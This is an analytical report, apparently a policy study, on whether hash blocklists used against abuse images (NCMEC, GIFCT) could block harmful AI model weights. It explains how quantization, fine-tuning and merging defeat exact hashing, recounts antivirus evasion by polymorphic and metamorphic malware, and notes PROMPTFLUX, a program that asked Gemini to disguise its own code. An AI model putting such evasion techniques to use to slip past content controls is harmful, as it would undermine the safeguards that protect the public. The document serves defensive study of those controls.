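Defenders of hash matching reply that most people who share these images don't try to evade detection. Dalins and colleagues point out that many changes to an image are a by-product of the services people use to send it, and PDQ's designers describe it as a tool for images that nobody has altered to defeat it. Farid (2021), in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*, presents the technique as a way to limit the redistribution of harmful material when neither human moderators nor AI can keep up with it. Hash matching can do this even if it fails against every skilled opponent.

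The high share of repeats among the images reported to NCMEC gives this some support, because it shows that many people still share known images in a form that software can recognise. But a successfully disguised image does not show up in those reports, and none of these studies measured how many people disguise their images.

The reply also assumes that evasion takes skill, which is true for now, but one capable programmer could put the method into an app that anyone can use. The 2026 attacks on PhotoDNA already run on an ordinary laptop.

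## How does GIFCT share hashes of terrorist content that is not always illegal?

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit whose members, all technology companies, share hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. The technology is much the same as for child abuse images. GIFCT says its database holds both cryptographic and perceptual hashes.

Unlike a child abuse image, a film of a terrorist attack can lawfully appear in a news report or a historian's archive. Praising an attack is generally legal in the United States, but some European countries punish it. GIFCT's members therefore had to agree among themselves on what to list, as the members of a blocklist for AI models would.

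### Members and governance

Naureen Chowdhury Fink, GIFCT's executive director, told the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at West Point, that Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube founded GIFCT as a consortium in 2017, when ISIS was exploiting social media. They turned it into an independent organisation after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. GIFCT's own staff had taken over managing the hash database by the end of 2022, according to GIFCT (2022).

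GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024. Its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) records that seven more joined in 2025, including TikTok, the AI developer Anthropic and the code-hosting platform GitHub. X, formerly Twitter, left to focus on its own safety work, bringing the total to 39.

An applicant must publicly prohibit terrorist activity on its service, let users report content and appeal removals, and regularly publish figures on what it takes down. It must also commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights, support civil society groups that challenge extremism, and show interest in technical tools such as the database. These requirements exclude sites that tolerate terrorist material. Ghayda Hassan, who then chaired GIFCT's advisory committee, acknowledged this problem in GIFCT's report for 2024, writing that the committee would look for ways to engage higher-risk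 platforms with less interest in regulation. A blocklist for model weights would probably have the same problem, since the hubs most willing to join would be those that already moderate what they host.

Only member companies may read the database, and they must first sign an information-sharing agreement. They must also follow a code of conduct. Governments have no access, according to GIFCT's *Do governments have access to the database?* (2022). Not every member uses the database. The 2024 report names 24 services that had connected or were connecting to it, and counts Facebook and Instagram separately from their owner, Meta.

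Large companies have dominated GIFCT's board, which in 2024 consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. In 2021, GIFCT published an assessment by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) that recommended opening the board to companies other than the founders. GIFCT did so at the end of 2025, when members elected Discord and Twitch, according to GIFCT's *2025* (2025). The advisory committee does not have the board's power, but most of its members come from civil society, and GIFCT requires the committee's chair to come from outside government.

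### What happens after a match

Suppose moderators at a video site that belongs to GIFCT remove an ISIS execution video. The site computes the video's hashes and adds them to the database, with labels for the type of file, the group behind it and the behaviour it shows. It does not share the video itself or any user data. Other members regularly check whether anything on their own services matches the database.

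When a member company finds a match, GIFCT lets the company decide what to do under its own terms of service. The company might delete the video, ask a moderator to review it, or leave it up because a news channel posted it. According to the 2024 report, adding a hash does not trigger "direct or automatic action" on another member's platform.

This is the main difference from the child abuse lists, whose members have little to decide because the images themselves are illegal. A GIFCT entry shows only that another member considered the file terrorist material. Under GIFCT's rule, however, a member can still program its own software to delete every match.

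### How the criteria widened

At first the database covered only images and videos produced by groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIS. Using the UN's list spared the companies from deciding who counted as a terrorist. However, Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cited a UN special rapporteur's concern that sanctions lists often reflect political decisions by member states and give those listed too little due process. It also warned that wrongful removals would disproportionately affect Muslim and Middle Eastern communities. It quoted a Twitter employee who said that aggressive enforcement against ISIS could also catch innocent accounts, such as those of Arabic-language broadcasters.

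The Christchurch gunman belonged to no group on the UN list. In 2019 GIFCT widened the criteria to include attackers' livestreams and recordings of their own violence. GIFCT (2021) then argued that the database also had to cover other material, such as attackers' manifestos. Members can now add hashes of manifestos and of PDFs carrying a terrorist group's branding, as well as links to pages that host listed material. GIFCT says it made these changes partly because the counterterrorism field is biased towards Islamist extremism.

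A member can now justify an entry by showing that the content is linked to a group on the UN list, shows certain behaviour, or relates to a particular attack. GIFCT creates a label for an attack when the perpetrators' own footage or writing is likely to spread online. It had created eleven of these labels by the end of 2024. Because members still define terrorism in slightly different ways, GIFCT tries to limit the criteria to severe material that most of them agree on.

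### What the database contains

At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 PDFs. Each item had between five and six hashes on average, probably because altered copies of an image or video add their own hashes. About 120,000 hashes, or 40% of those with an incident label, relate to a 2022 attack in Udaipur, India, in which the attackers released a video of a killing.

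About 91% of all hashes had a behaviour label.

| Behaviour label | Share of hashes with a behaviour label | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.9% | 1.6 million |
| Graphic violence | 16.7% | 350,000 |
| Recruitment and instruction | 5.3% | 110,000 |
| Imminent credible threats | 2.1% | 45,000 |

The glorification label covers about seven in ten hashes in the database and depends more on judgement than any other label. A moderator can usually see whether a video shows graphic violence, but has to interpret its message to decide whether it glorifies an attack. The same clip may glorify the attack when one account posts it and document it when another does.

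Members can record whether they agree with an entry and its labels. By the end of 2024 they had done so for only about 2% of hashes, nearly always agreeing. They may have agreed with the other 98% without recording it, or may never have looked at them. NCMEC, by contrast, has three people approve each image it adds to its own list.

Members sometimes withdraw hashes they submitted, for example after a review or an objection from another company. In 2024 they withdrew enough that the total number of hashes fell slightly, even though the number of distinct items grew by 38,000.

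The database grew slowly in 2025, to about 2.4 million hashes, of which members added roughly 123,500 that year. GIFCT activated its procedure for responding to attacks 14 times, up from seven in 2024, but it revised the procedure in 2025, so the two figures may not be comparable.

### Content cartels and the missing audit

*The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), an essay by the legal scholar evelyn douek for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is the best-known criticism of such arrangements. When platforms decide together what to remove, douek argued, one company's mistake can spread to the others, and users cannot easily find out who made it. Smaller companies may also adopt the standards of the largest. The essay accepted that cooperation has real benefits, because people move banned material between sites and small companies cannot find all of it alone. It mainly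 objected to cooperation without independent oversight.

Each GIFCT member chooses what to do about a match, so GIFCT can argue that its members do not decide together. This argument is fair for a company like YouTube, which has a large moderation staff, but weaker for a small company, which has few people to check matches and may find it easier to delete them all. GIFCT does not appear to publish how often members remove matching content or how often a person reviews it first, so outsiders cannot tell how independent these decisions are.

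No outside body appears to have checked the entries themselves, as Concentrix did for NCMEC's list. An audit would be harder for GIFCT's database because GIFCT does not store the images and videos, so an auditor would have to ask each contributing company for its copies. Companies also delete removed content after a time to comply with privacy law. GIFCT gives this as one reason a member may choose to withdraw a hash, but withdrawal is optional, so the database may contain entries that nobody can check any more. Anyone building a list of model weights could avoid this problem by keeping a secure copy of every listed file.

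GIFCT has responded to its critics mostly by publishing more. It explained the database in a video, began issuing detailed transparency reports and consulted civil society groups. BSR credits these efforts with helping to win outsiders' trust, though GIFCT had been BSR's client. In *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight*, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, academics and human rights groups, also credits GIFCT with building in safeguards. Participants in the discussion that the paper reports wanted companies and database operators to assess the risks continuously. None of these efforts or assessments measures how many of the database's entries are wrong.

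Other critics think GIFCT asks too little of its members. New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* objects that GIFCT sets no standard for how quickly a company should remove a match, and that companies can cite their membership as proof that they have met their responsibilities. The article also doubts that every site will join, mentioning TikTok and the video host Streamable, but both have since become members.

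Wider membership has not rid file-sharing sites, the most similar of these services to a model hub, of extremist material. In a summary of a report with the British Home Office, GIFCT concedes that such material remains available there despite hash matching and rules against it. People post links to the files on other sites, where moderators struggle to identify them.

### The OnlyFans lawsuits

In February 2022 three adult performers sued Meta and the companies behind OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. They alleged that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to put performers who used rival sites on Meta's internal list of dangerous organisations and individuals. They claimed that Meta had then added hashes of the performers' content to the GIFCT database, which led other platforms to hide or delete their posts. FanCentro, a competitor of OnlyFans, had filed a similar suit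 in Florida in November 2021, and Jezebel's *OnlyFans Bribed Meta to Put Thousands of Adult Entertainers on Terrorist Watch* counted three suits in all.

OnlyFans and Meta said the claims had no merit. A GIFCT spokesperson told reporters that the organisation knew of no evidence for them, according to Engadget.

The performers' case went well at first. In November 2022 Judge William Alsup refused to dismiss the claims against Meta (Poritz 2022, *Meta Fails to Shake Performers' OnlyFans 'Bribery' Lawsuit*). He ruled that Section 230, the American law that broadly shields platforms from liability for what their users post, did not block the suit. The complaint included what looked like records of bank transfers to Meta executives.

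The executives then denied under oath that they had taken any money, the banks produced nothing to support the transfer records, and in July 2023 the performers withdrew the bribery allegation. Alsup also dropped OnlyFans's owner from the case because his court had no jurisdiction over the British company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Wins Dismissal in Instagram Traffic Conspiracy Case* (2023).

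In its request for judgment without a trial, Meta (2024) said that a Meta manager had found none of the three performers on the internal list, nor any of 50 other performers chosen at random from a list of people who had complained about restrictions. Meta said it had also offered to hash the three performers' pictures and compare them with the GIFCT database, but that the performers never sent any. It added that TikTok, which did not then use the database, had restricted the performers' posts too.

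Alsup ruled for Meta on 23 September 2024. He wrote that the performers had ample opportunity to look for proof and found none, according to ClassAction.org's *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans ‘Blacklisted’ Certain Adult Performers from Social Media*. He criticised Meta's "questionable recordkeeping" of its internal list. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Lawsuit Claiming it Blacklisted OnlyFans Competitors* (2024) also reported that he admonished the company. It is unclear how the other two suits ended.

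The case is therefore not evidence that anyone misused the GIFCT database, but it does show how hard it is for people to find out whether they are on such a list. The performers could not search the database themselves and had to rely on Meta's offer to do it for them. Meta's internal list changes constantly, so the manager's search of it covered only the days he ran it. To look for earlier entries, Meta searched its documents for nominations to the list. A dated record of every addition and removal would have answered the question much faster.

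The judgment also seems to leave open what a company would owe if it deliberately put a rival's material on a shared list. Alsup allowed the claims to proceed in 2022 because the performers alleged a scheme to suppress competition, but they could not prove the scheme, so the court did not have to decide this. The question would matter more for model weights, because AI companies would probably help run the list and many listed files could be competitors' products or versions of them.

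### The 2024 review

In 2024 GIFCT asked a working group to review the database, its criteria, how members used it and how well it worked. Researchers from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), an American research centre, led the group, which included member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, the group recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, which GIFCT promised to implement during 2025. GIFCT's report for 2024 adds that the findings covered barriers that keep members from giving feedback on hashes.

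GIFCT has published little about which recommendations it carried out. Its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) describes a revised procedure for responding to attacks and a new online portal for members, but no change to the database's criteria or feedback system. GIFCT has also written a new confidentiality agreement to prepare for sharing information other than hashes, according to its *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*.

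### Listing by agreement

GIFCT's members built a working list without waiting for governments to agree on what terrorism is. They could also change it quickly. Footage of the Christchurch attack became eligible in the year of the attack, and manifestos became eligible two years later. But the people whose posts are affected by the wider list had no vote on these changes, and no court or parliament had to approve them.

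GIFCT's founders also started with material from groups the UN had already named, and added harder cases only once the database was running. AI companies have no comparable starting point, so the members of a model blocklist would have to settle the hardest disagreement before adding their first entry.

Companies join GIFCT voluntarily and can leave when they choose. X, a founding member that was connected to the hash database in 2024, left in 2025. A model hub could likewise leave a shared list of model weights if it disliked an entry, or if refusing to host a popular model began to drive users away.

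## Why do ordinary changes to a model file defeat exact matching?

GIFCT's members can usually recognise a listed video after someone has compressed it, because its perceptual hash barely changes. Model weights have no established equivalent of perceptual hashing, although researchers are developing similarity tests. Thorn's guide tells hosts to look for matching cryptographic hashes, which find only byte-for-byte copies. People who work with open-weight models constantly change the bytes, nearly always for practical reasons.

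### What the files contain

A safetensors file has a text header followed by the weights. The header has an entry describing each tensor, or table of weights, and the eight bytes before the header give its length, according to the safetensors documentation.

A tutorial on Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, prints out the 30,368-byte header of SmolLM-135M, a small language model. The first entry describes a table of 49,152 rows and 576 columns, or 28.3 million weights. Each weight is a 32-bit (four-byte) number, so the table's data runs from position 0 to position 113,246,208. Positions count from the end of the header, so the first weight starts 30,376 bytes into the file.

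GGUF files also put descriptive information before the weights, but they include more of it. According to the specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, a GGUF file should contain everything a program needs to load the model. It can also record the model's author and licence, and the name of the person who quantized it, so two people who produce identical weights can end up with different files.

In both formats the weights take up nearly all of the space, but a hash of the whole file covers the descriptions too.

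### Changing one bit

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the digits. When the number is 0.5, the last digit bit is worth 2^-24, or about 0.00000006, so flipping it changes the number to 0.50000006.

A model with this one change behaves the same in practice. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) surveyed the public language models on Hugging Face and found that most of their storage is in BF16, a 16-bit format. The next number above 0.5 in BF16 is about 0.5039, so converting a model from 32 bits to BF16 shifts most weights by far more than the flipped bit does.

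The SHA-256 code, however, changes completely, so nobody can tell from the two codes that the models are almost identical.

### What each routine operation changes

Uploaders often correct a model's description or licence, which a GGUF file stores together with the weights. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* (2024) gives the example of someone who edits one line and must re-upload several gigabytes. The edit changes the file's hash even though the weights stay the same.

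Saving a model in pieces of a different size has a similar effect. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, as 15 safetensors files. If a user saves it again as 30 files, none of them will match the originals, even though every table is intact. Programs may also save the tables in a different order. According to Wang and colleagues, the tables in many safetensors files are in alphabetical order, whatever order the base model used.

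Changing a model's precision changes the bytes that store its weights. In a typical file, 0.5 is stored as the four bytes 00 00 00 3F in 32-bit format, as 00 3F in BF16, and as 00 38 in FP16, another 16-bit format. Bin Adil and Aamir found a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 whose weights were almost identical to its parent's but stored in a different 16-bit format.

Converting a model from safetensors to GGUF changes the header and the names of the tables. If the precision stays the same, most tables can keep their exact bytes. For Llama-type models, however, the usual converter reorders the rows of each layer's "query" and "key" tables, which help the model decide which earlier words to draw on. This changes those tables' hashes, even though the numbers in them are the same.

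Quantization replaces nearly every number in a model file. In a simple version, the software divides each table of weights into small groups and chooses a scale for each group. If the scale is 0.01, it stores a weight of 0.052 as the whole number 5, which is read back as 0.05 when the model runs. The 4-bit method in Mirai Labs' *Mirai's Qwen3.6-27B Medium Quantization* (2026) stores two extra numbers for each group of 64 weights, which brings the total to about 4.3 bits per weight. Mirai Labs also transforms the weights beforehand to reduce extreme values. It reports that the quantized model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, is within random variation of the original's.

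Some conversion recipes leave part of the model unchanged. *gemma 4 31B it FP8*, an 8-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 31B by prithivMLmods, does not convert the output layer or the parts that process images, so the weight tables in those parts can keep their original hashes.

Fine-tuning the whole model usually changes a great many weights very slightly, which defeats exact matching as surely as large changes would. Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their bases and found that the differences between weights clustered tightly around zero. Most of the changed bits were among the lowest digits, and the sign almost never flipped.

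Fine-tuning only a few layers leaves the others unchanged. Adding words to the model's vocabulary is a borderline case, because it adds rows to one large table without necessarily changing the existing ones.

Merging combines two or more models into one, often by averaging their weights. If one parent has 0.50 in some position and the other has 0.54, an equal merge has 0.52 there. Bin Adil and Aamir note that every mainstream merging method works more or less like this, table by table, so a merged table matches neither parent's unless the parents' tables were identical.

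A LoRA adapter leaves the base model's files untouched. In a random sample of 1,742 repositories, Wang and colleagues found that 388 (22%) held adapters or similar files smaller than 500 megabytes. A hub could list the hash of a harmful adapter, but listing the base model's hashes would block a model that many people use for other things. If someone adds the adapter's changes to the base model and uploads the result, the altered tables get new hashes.

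### How many versions one release can have

Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April 2026, according to BatiAI's *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF*. Hugging Face listed 288 quantized versions of it at the end of May and 714 by 21 August, counting only those whose uploaders had named it as the base model.

Each of the 714 is a repository, which may hold many files. *Qwen3.6 27B i1 GGUF*, from mradermacher, holds 23 quantized files of 7.2 to 22.2 gigabytes, so that users can choose one that fits their computer's memory. The same uploader offers another set made by a slightly different method. There are therefore probably thousands of distinct files, not counting fine-tuned models, merges and any versions whose uploaders left the base model field blank. These versions are also popular, and BatiAI reports more than 100,000 downloads of its set.

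Developers also publish several versions of a model themselves. Google offers Gemma 4 in its ordinary form and in separate low-precision collections, including one for mobile phones.

Counts of fine-tuned versions can be even higher. In August 2026, Hugging Face listed 1,966 for Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller Qwen model. That figure is rough because it includes a set of 4-bit quantized copies made by hipfire, a program for running models on AMD graphics cards.

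If a blocklist contained only the hashes of Qwen3.6-27B's 15 original files, it would miss practically all of the model's quantized versions, even if none of their uploaders were trying to hide anything.

### Hashing smaller pieces

A hub could instead compute a separate SHA-256 hash for each table of weights. If each hash covered only the numbers and not the table's name, it would stay the same when someone edited the header, split the weights across files differently or reordered the tables.

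Files can also be hashed in even smaller pieces. Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* describes how the hub cuts files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and hashes each one, mainly to avoid storing or uploading the same data twice. Software slides a small window along the file and starts a new chunk wherever the bytes in the window meet a certain mathematical condition. Inserting a line into the header changes the chunk containing that line, but the later boundaries depend only on nearby data, so they fall at the same points in the data as before. With fixed-length chunks, the insertion would shift every later boundary and change every later hash.

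The table shows whether an altered model would still match hashes of the original.

| Operation | Whole-file hash | Hash of each table of weights | Hash of each chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-uploading or renaming the file | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Editing metadata | No match | Matches | Nearly all match |
| Splitting into different files | No match | Matches | Nearly all match |
| Changing precision | No match | Almost none match | Almost none match |
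| Converting to GGUF at the same precision | No match | Most match, except reordered tables | Most match, except in reordered tables |
| Quantizing | No match | Only tables left at their original precision match | Only chunks from those tables match |
| Fine-tuning every layer | No match | Almost none match | Almost none match |
| Fine-tuning a few layers | Only files without a changed layer can match | Unchanged layers match | Unchanged layers match |
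| Merging with another model | No match | Only tables that the parents share match | Only data that the parents share matches |
| Adding a separate LoRA adapter | Base matches, adapter does not | Base matches, adapter does not | Base matches, adapter does not |

Full fine-tuning defeats exact matching of even the smallest pieces, because a 64-kilobyte chunk holds about 32,000 weights in a 16-bit format and changing any one of them changes the chunk's hash. If training altered only one weight in a thousand, at random, the chance that a given chunk would stay unchanged would be less than one in 100 trillion.

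Wang and colleagues measured how much data these methods match across a sample of 1,742 repositories. All of them belonged to five model families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so one might expect much of their data to repeat.

| What is hashed | Share of data that repeated | Distinct hashes per repository, on average | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 3.8% | 3 | 6,503 MB per second |
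| Tables of weights | 11.1% | 260 | 1,350 MB per second |
| Chunks | 12.1% | 127,000 | 52 MB per second |

Even hashing small chunks, the finest method, found that only about an eighth of the data repeated exactly. Nearly all of the gain came from hashing tables instead of whole files. Hashing chunks added one more percentage point but needed almost 500 times as many hashes. At 127,000 hashes per model, a list covering about 100 models would be as long as NCMEC's main list of abuse images. An advantage of chunks is that they still match the old rows of a vocabulary table after someone adds new ones.

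Hugging Face (2024) gave a higher range of 30–85% for some fine-tuned models and many training checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. In two successive versions of a file from GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, only 136 of the second version's 548 megabytes were new. The two estimates are compatible because Hugging Face chose cases where it expected a lot of repetition, while Wang and colleagues sampled repositories at random. The lower figure is the better guide to what a blocklist would encounter, but it measures repeated bytes. For flagging a model for review, what matters is the share of altered models that have at least one matching piece, which could be much higher.

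Matching individual weight tables might work better on quantized files than the table of operations suggests. Hugging Face's chunk method reduced one repository of many quantized versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 191 gigabytes to 97. Quantization recipes mix several precisions, and two recipes often treat some of the same weight tables in the same way. The organisation running a blocklist could therefore quantize a listed model with the common recipes and add the resulting hashes. This would probably catch some versions made by other people, but not those made with new software or different settings, and the GGUF specification already includes more than 20 low-precision number formats.

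Hashing pieces of a file also makes false matches more likely. Suppose someone fine-tunes the last two layers of a popular, harmless model to make it dangerous, and a hub lists the hashes of all the tables in the dangerous version. Most of those tables also appear in the harmless model and other versions of it, so the hub would flag those too. The list's managers would have to remove the hashes of every table that appears in a lawful model, and of trivial tables such as those full of zeros. Only the hashes from the two altered layers would remain, and fine-tuning those layers again would defeat the list.

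### What exact matching can still do

Many people upload model files without changing them. Wang and colleagues counted about 5.7 million model files on Hugging Face, of which 1.18 million were exact duplicates of others. A third of all repositories contained at least one duplicate, often because a user had re-uploaded someone else's model. The duplicates were smaller than average and made up only 8% of the data, so they are probably less common among large weight files than among all files.

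We don't know how often people re-upload a model unchanged after a hub has removed it. Civitai's 380 blocked attempts suggest that some do, at least for image models. Others might quantize the model first just to get a smaller copy. Antivirus companies ran into a similar limit when malware authors began producing many variants of each program.

At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured, hashing a 15-gigabyte model to check whether it is an unchanged copy takes two or three seconds, and the lookup is almost instant. Whole-file matches are almost never false, so a hub could block those uploads automatically and send matches on individual tables to a person for review.

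## What happened to antivirus signatures when malware began to change its own code?

In antivirus software, a signature is a byte pattern or hash that identifies a known malicious program. Antivirus companies have kept lists of signatures since the late 1980s, and malware authors have tried to evade them ever since. The history of these lists shows how well a blocklist works against opponents who adapt.

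A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The first viruses made identical copies, which were easy to find. According to Nachenberg's *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997), researchers looked for a sequence of instructions that appeared in every copy of a new virus and in no other program, then added it to the scanner's list. The scanner searched the programs on a computer for every sequence on the list.

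Some of these lists were public. The trade journal Virus Bulletin (1990) printed patterns of 10 to 16 bytes for most of the IBM PC viruses its editors had seen, and readers could type them into an ordinary disk-search program. A signature covers only a small part of a file, so unlike a hash of the whole file, it still matches when the virus has infected a program that nobody has checked before.

### Encrypted and polymorphic viruses

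Virus writers responded by encrypting most of the virus, usually with a different key for each copy. A computer can't run encrypted code, so each copy began with a short routine that decrypted the rest. Nachenberg reported that most of these routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was enough for a signature. But short signatures match harmless programs more often, so scanners also tried to decrypt the virus as a second check.

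A polymorphic virus changes its decryption routine as well. According to *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, the first was 1260, which Mark Washburn made by modifying an older virus. 1260 scattered random instructions that had no effect among the ones that did the decrypting, and it also varied the order. Virus Bulletin's technical editor, Fridrik Skulason, found that the longest run of bytes common to all copies was three. A given three-byte pattern turns up about once every 17 million bytes in random data, which is too often for a usable signature. The journal's entry for 1260 read "No search pattern is possible."

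Skulason could still describe how to find it. Every infected file began with a jump to a point 1,260 bytes before its end, and the same few decryption instructions always appeared, in some order, within the next 39 bytes. Checking for this required a small program written for one virus, whereas detecting earlier viruses had required only a new line in a list.

In 1992 a Bulgarian virus writer who used the name Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that gave any virus a new decryption routine each time it spread. Dark Avenger uploaded it to public bulletin boards with instructions and a phone number for technical support, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy*. People could now write polymorphic viruses without knowing how to build such an engine.

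Many scanners missed the first virus that used the mutation engine. The newspaper article *New Computer Viruses* reported that researchers then worked out how to detect the engine itself, so one detection method could cover many viruses. Making detection reliable took longer. In *Hunting For Metamorphic*, Ször and Ferrie (2001) recalled tests in which most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Even a small miss rate could be serious, because the missed copies kept spreading after the user had removed the others.

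### Making the virus decrypt itself

By 1997 several companies had a general way to detect polymorphic viruses. A polymorphic virus must decrypt itself before it can do anything, and the decrypted code is the same in every copy. The scanner therefore runs a suspect program in an emulator, a simulated computer where the program can do no damage, and searches the simulated memory for signatures at intervals. Nachenberg wrote that this let researchers add detection for a new polymorphic virus within minutes or hours, while the virus's author might have spent weeks or months on its mutation engine.

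Scanners have to decide when to stop running a program, because most programs are clean and a scanner can't run each of them for long. Nachenberg estimated that five minutes per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses but would be too slow for ordinary users. Virus writers exploited this time limit by making their programs do nothing useful for a long time before decrypting. Others wrote viruses that spread only on certain days or only with an internet connection, so an emulator might detect nothing suspicious.

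Packers raise the same problem. A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds a routine that restores it in memory at launch. A criminal can repack the same malware for each victim with almost no effort. Legitimate developers also use packers, to make programs smaller or harder to copy, so packing alone doesn't show that a program is malicious.

### Metamorphic code

A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body, so the emulator never reaches a fixed piece of code. Early metamorphic viruses made modest changes. Regswap, from 1998, kept the same instructions but changed which of the processor's storage slots they used. Scanners could find it with a wildcard pattern, a signature that accepts any value in some positions. Ghost, from 2000, shuffled its ten blocks of code into any of 3,628,800 orders, but each block stayed recognisable.

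Zperm, also from 2000, inserted jumps and meaningless instructions throughout its code and sometimes replaced instructions with equivalent ones. Ször and Ferrie concluded that search patterns could not find it on disk or in memory. A scanner had to analyse the code, ignore the filler and check whether the essential instructions occurred in the right order.

Simpler tests produced false positives. For example, the virus Zmist often made one section of a program at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory than on disk, but some packers do this too.

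### Fuzzy hashes, behaviour and reputation

Fuzzy hashes are short codes that stay similar when a file changes slightly. They are roughly like perceptual hashes for pictures, but they work on any file and compare only its bytes, not what it does. Malware analysts use them mainly to group related samples.

Two similarity hashes are common. The older, ssdeep, cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on the nearby bytes, much as Hugging Face's chunking does, and keeps one character for each piece. It scores the similarity of two files from 0 to 100 by comparing their strings of characters. TLSH, from the security company Trend Micro, slides a five-byte window along the file and counts how often different combinations of bytes occur. Its hash records whether each of 128 counts is high or low relative to the others. Encryption defeats both methods because encrypted data looks random.

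Neither ssdeep nor TLSH is likely to work well on model weights. Fine-tuning a whole model changes nearly every piece that ssdeep would compare. TLSH might wrongly match unrelated models, since models stored in the same number format probably contain similar mixtures of bytes.

Behaviour monitoring tracks what a program does on the user's computer rather than what its file looks like. OpenText (2025), a report by a company that sells antivirus products, recommends recording the processes a program starts, its network connections and its changes to Windows settings. If a program starts encrypting every document, antivirus software can stop it even if its code is new. However, the malware is already running by the time anyone notices, and backup or encryption tools may do similar things for good reasons.

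In a cloud reputation system, the antivirus company's servers record when a file first appeared, how many computers have it and who published it. The antivirus software treats a program that millions of people have used for years as safe and one that nobody has seen before as suspect. Malware authors who make a new file for every victim therefore make their files look suspicious.

The drawback is that legitimate software is also new at first. The computers in OpenText's network encounter hundreds of thousands of never-before-seen application files every day. Many of these are presumably ordinary updates or programs that companies wrote for their own staff.

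### Why no scanner can be perfect

Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program can identify every virus without error. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, which correctly answers whether any program is a virus. A virus writer could put a copy of the detector inside a new program and have the program use it to check itself. If the answer is "virus", the program exits without spreading, so it isn't a virus. If the answer is "not a virus", the program spreads, so it is one. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect one cannot exist.

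Having a sample of a virus does not always make it possible to detect that virus. Chess and White's *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) describes a virus that replaces part of its own code with a random program each time it spreads. For any detector someone writes, one possible copy of the virus contains that detector and does the opposite of what it predicts, so the detector is wrong about that copy. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur describe similar results for other questions that matter to antivirus companies, including whether a program will unpack hidden code.

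These proofs cover every possible program, but a scanner only needs to do well on programs that exist. Chess and White noted that every widely used scanner would wrongly flag an enormous number of harmless files, but that nobody minds because those files will never be on anyone's computer. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, adds that a scanner can avoid one type of error completely, either by flagging everything and missing no viruses or by flagging nothing and raising no false alarms. Companies choose a balance between missed viruses and false alarms.

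Cohen also made a simpler point that is more relevant to lists. Someone can write a detector for any given virus, but someone can also write a virus that evades any given detector. In Cohen's example, a detector looks for a virus whose first line is 1234567, and the virus's author evades it by changing the line to 123456.

### Signatures in 2025 and 2026

Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reported that the company's systems detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day between November 2024 and October 2025, 7% more than a year earlier. Some of these files may not have been new. NCMEC's list, built up over many years, contains 12.1 million hashes, about as many as the malicious files Kaspersky detected in 24 days.

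OpenText found that 86.5% of the malware variants it saw in 2024 appeared only once, which it attributes to attackers making a new version for each infection. The share has stayed between 86.2% and 87.5% since 2019. By contrast, another security company, WatchGuard, saw detections of new malware on its customers' computers rise by 1,548% in the second half of 2025, although the total volume of malware fell slightly, according to Channel Insider's *WatchGuard* (2026). A jump this large in one company's data may come from a few campaigns that generated huge numbers of files.

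It is hard to tell how much language models have contributed. In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that asked Google's Gemini model for disguised versions of its own code. Google thought its author was still testing it. In the 1990s a virus called Apparition already carried its own source code, added or removed junk code, and recompiled itself if it found the necessary software on the computer. Ször and Ferrie remarked that changing source code is much simpler than changing a compiled program. Language models make it simpler still, but attackers were already producing a new file for most infections before these models were widely available.

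Signatures are still useful because some variants reach many computers, even though each counts only once among the variants. The table uses OpenText's percentages to estimate the minimum number of infections from 1,000 variants. The estimate counts the report's "handful of PCs" as two to ten, and the last row is what remains after rounding.

| Computers that had the variant | Variants | Fewest possible infections | Infections after the first |
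|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 865 | 865 | 0 |
| 2–10 | 116 | 232 | 116 |
| 11–100 | 17 | 187 | 170 |
| More than 100 | 2 | 202 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,486 | 486 |

If a company had listed each variant as soon as it appeared, it could have blocked about a third of these infections. The true share could be much higher, since some variants may have reached thousands of computers, or lower, since real lists take time to update.

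Signatures are also fast and rarely wrong, so a scanner can use them before trying slower methods. They can identify exactly which malware is present, which helps remove it. Because emulators search decrypted memory for signatures, one signature can detect any number of differently encrypted copies.

### How far the comparison with model weights holds

A hash list of model weights would share the main weakness of a malware hash list, because files are easy to change. In one respect, weights are even harder to block this way than malware. Random changes to a program usually make it crash, so virus writers had to build elaborate mutation engines, but a model still works after small changes to all its weights.

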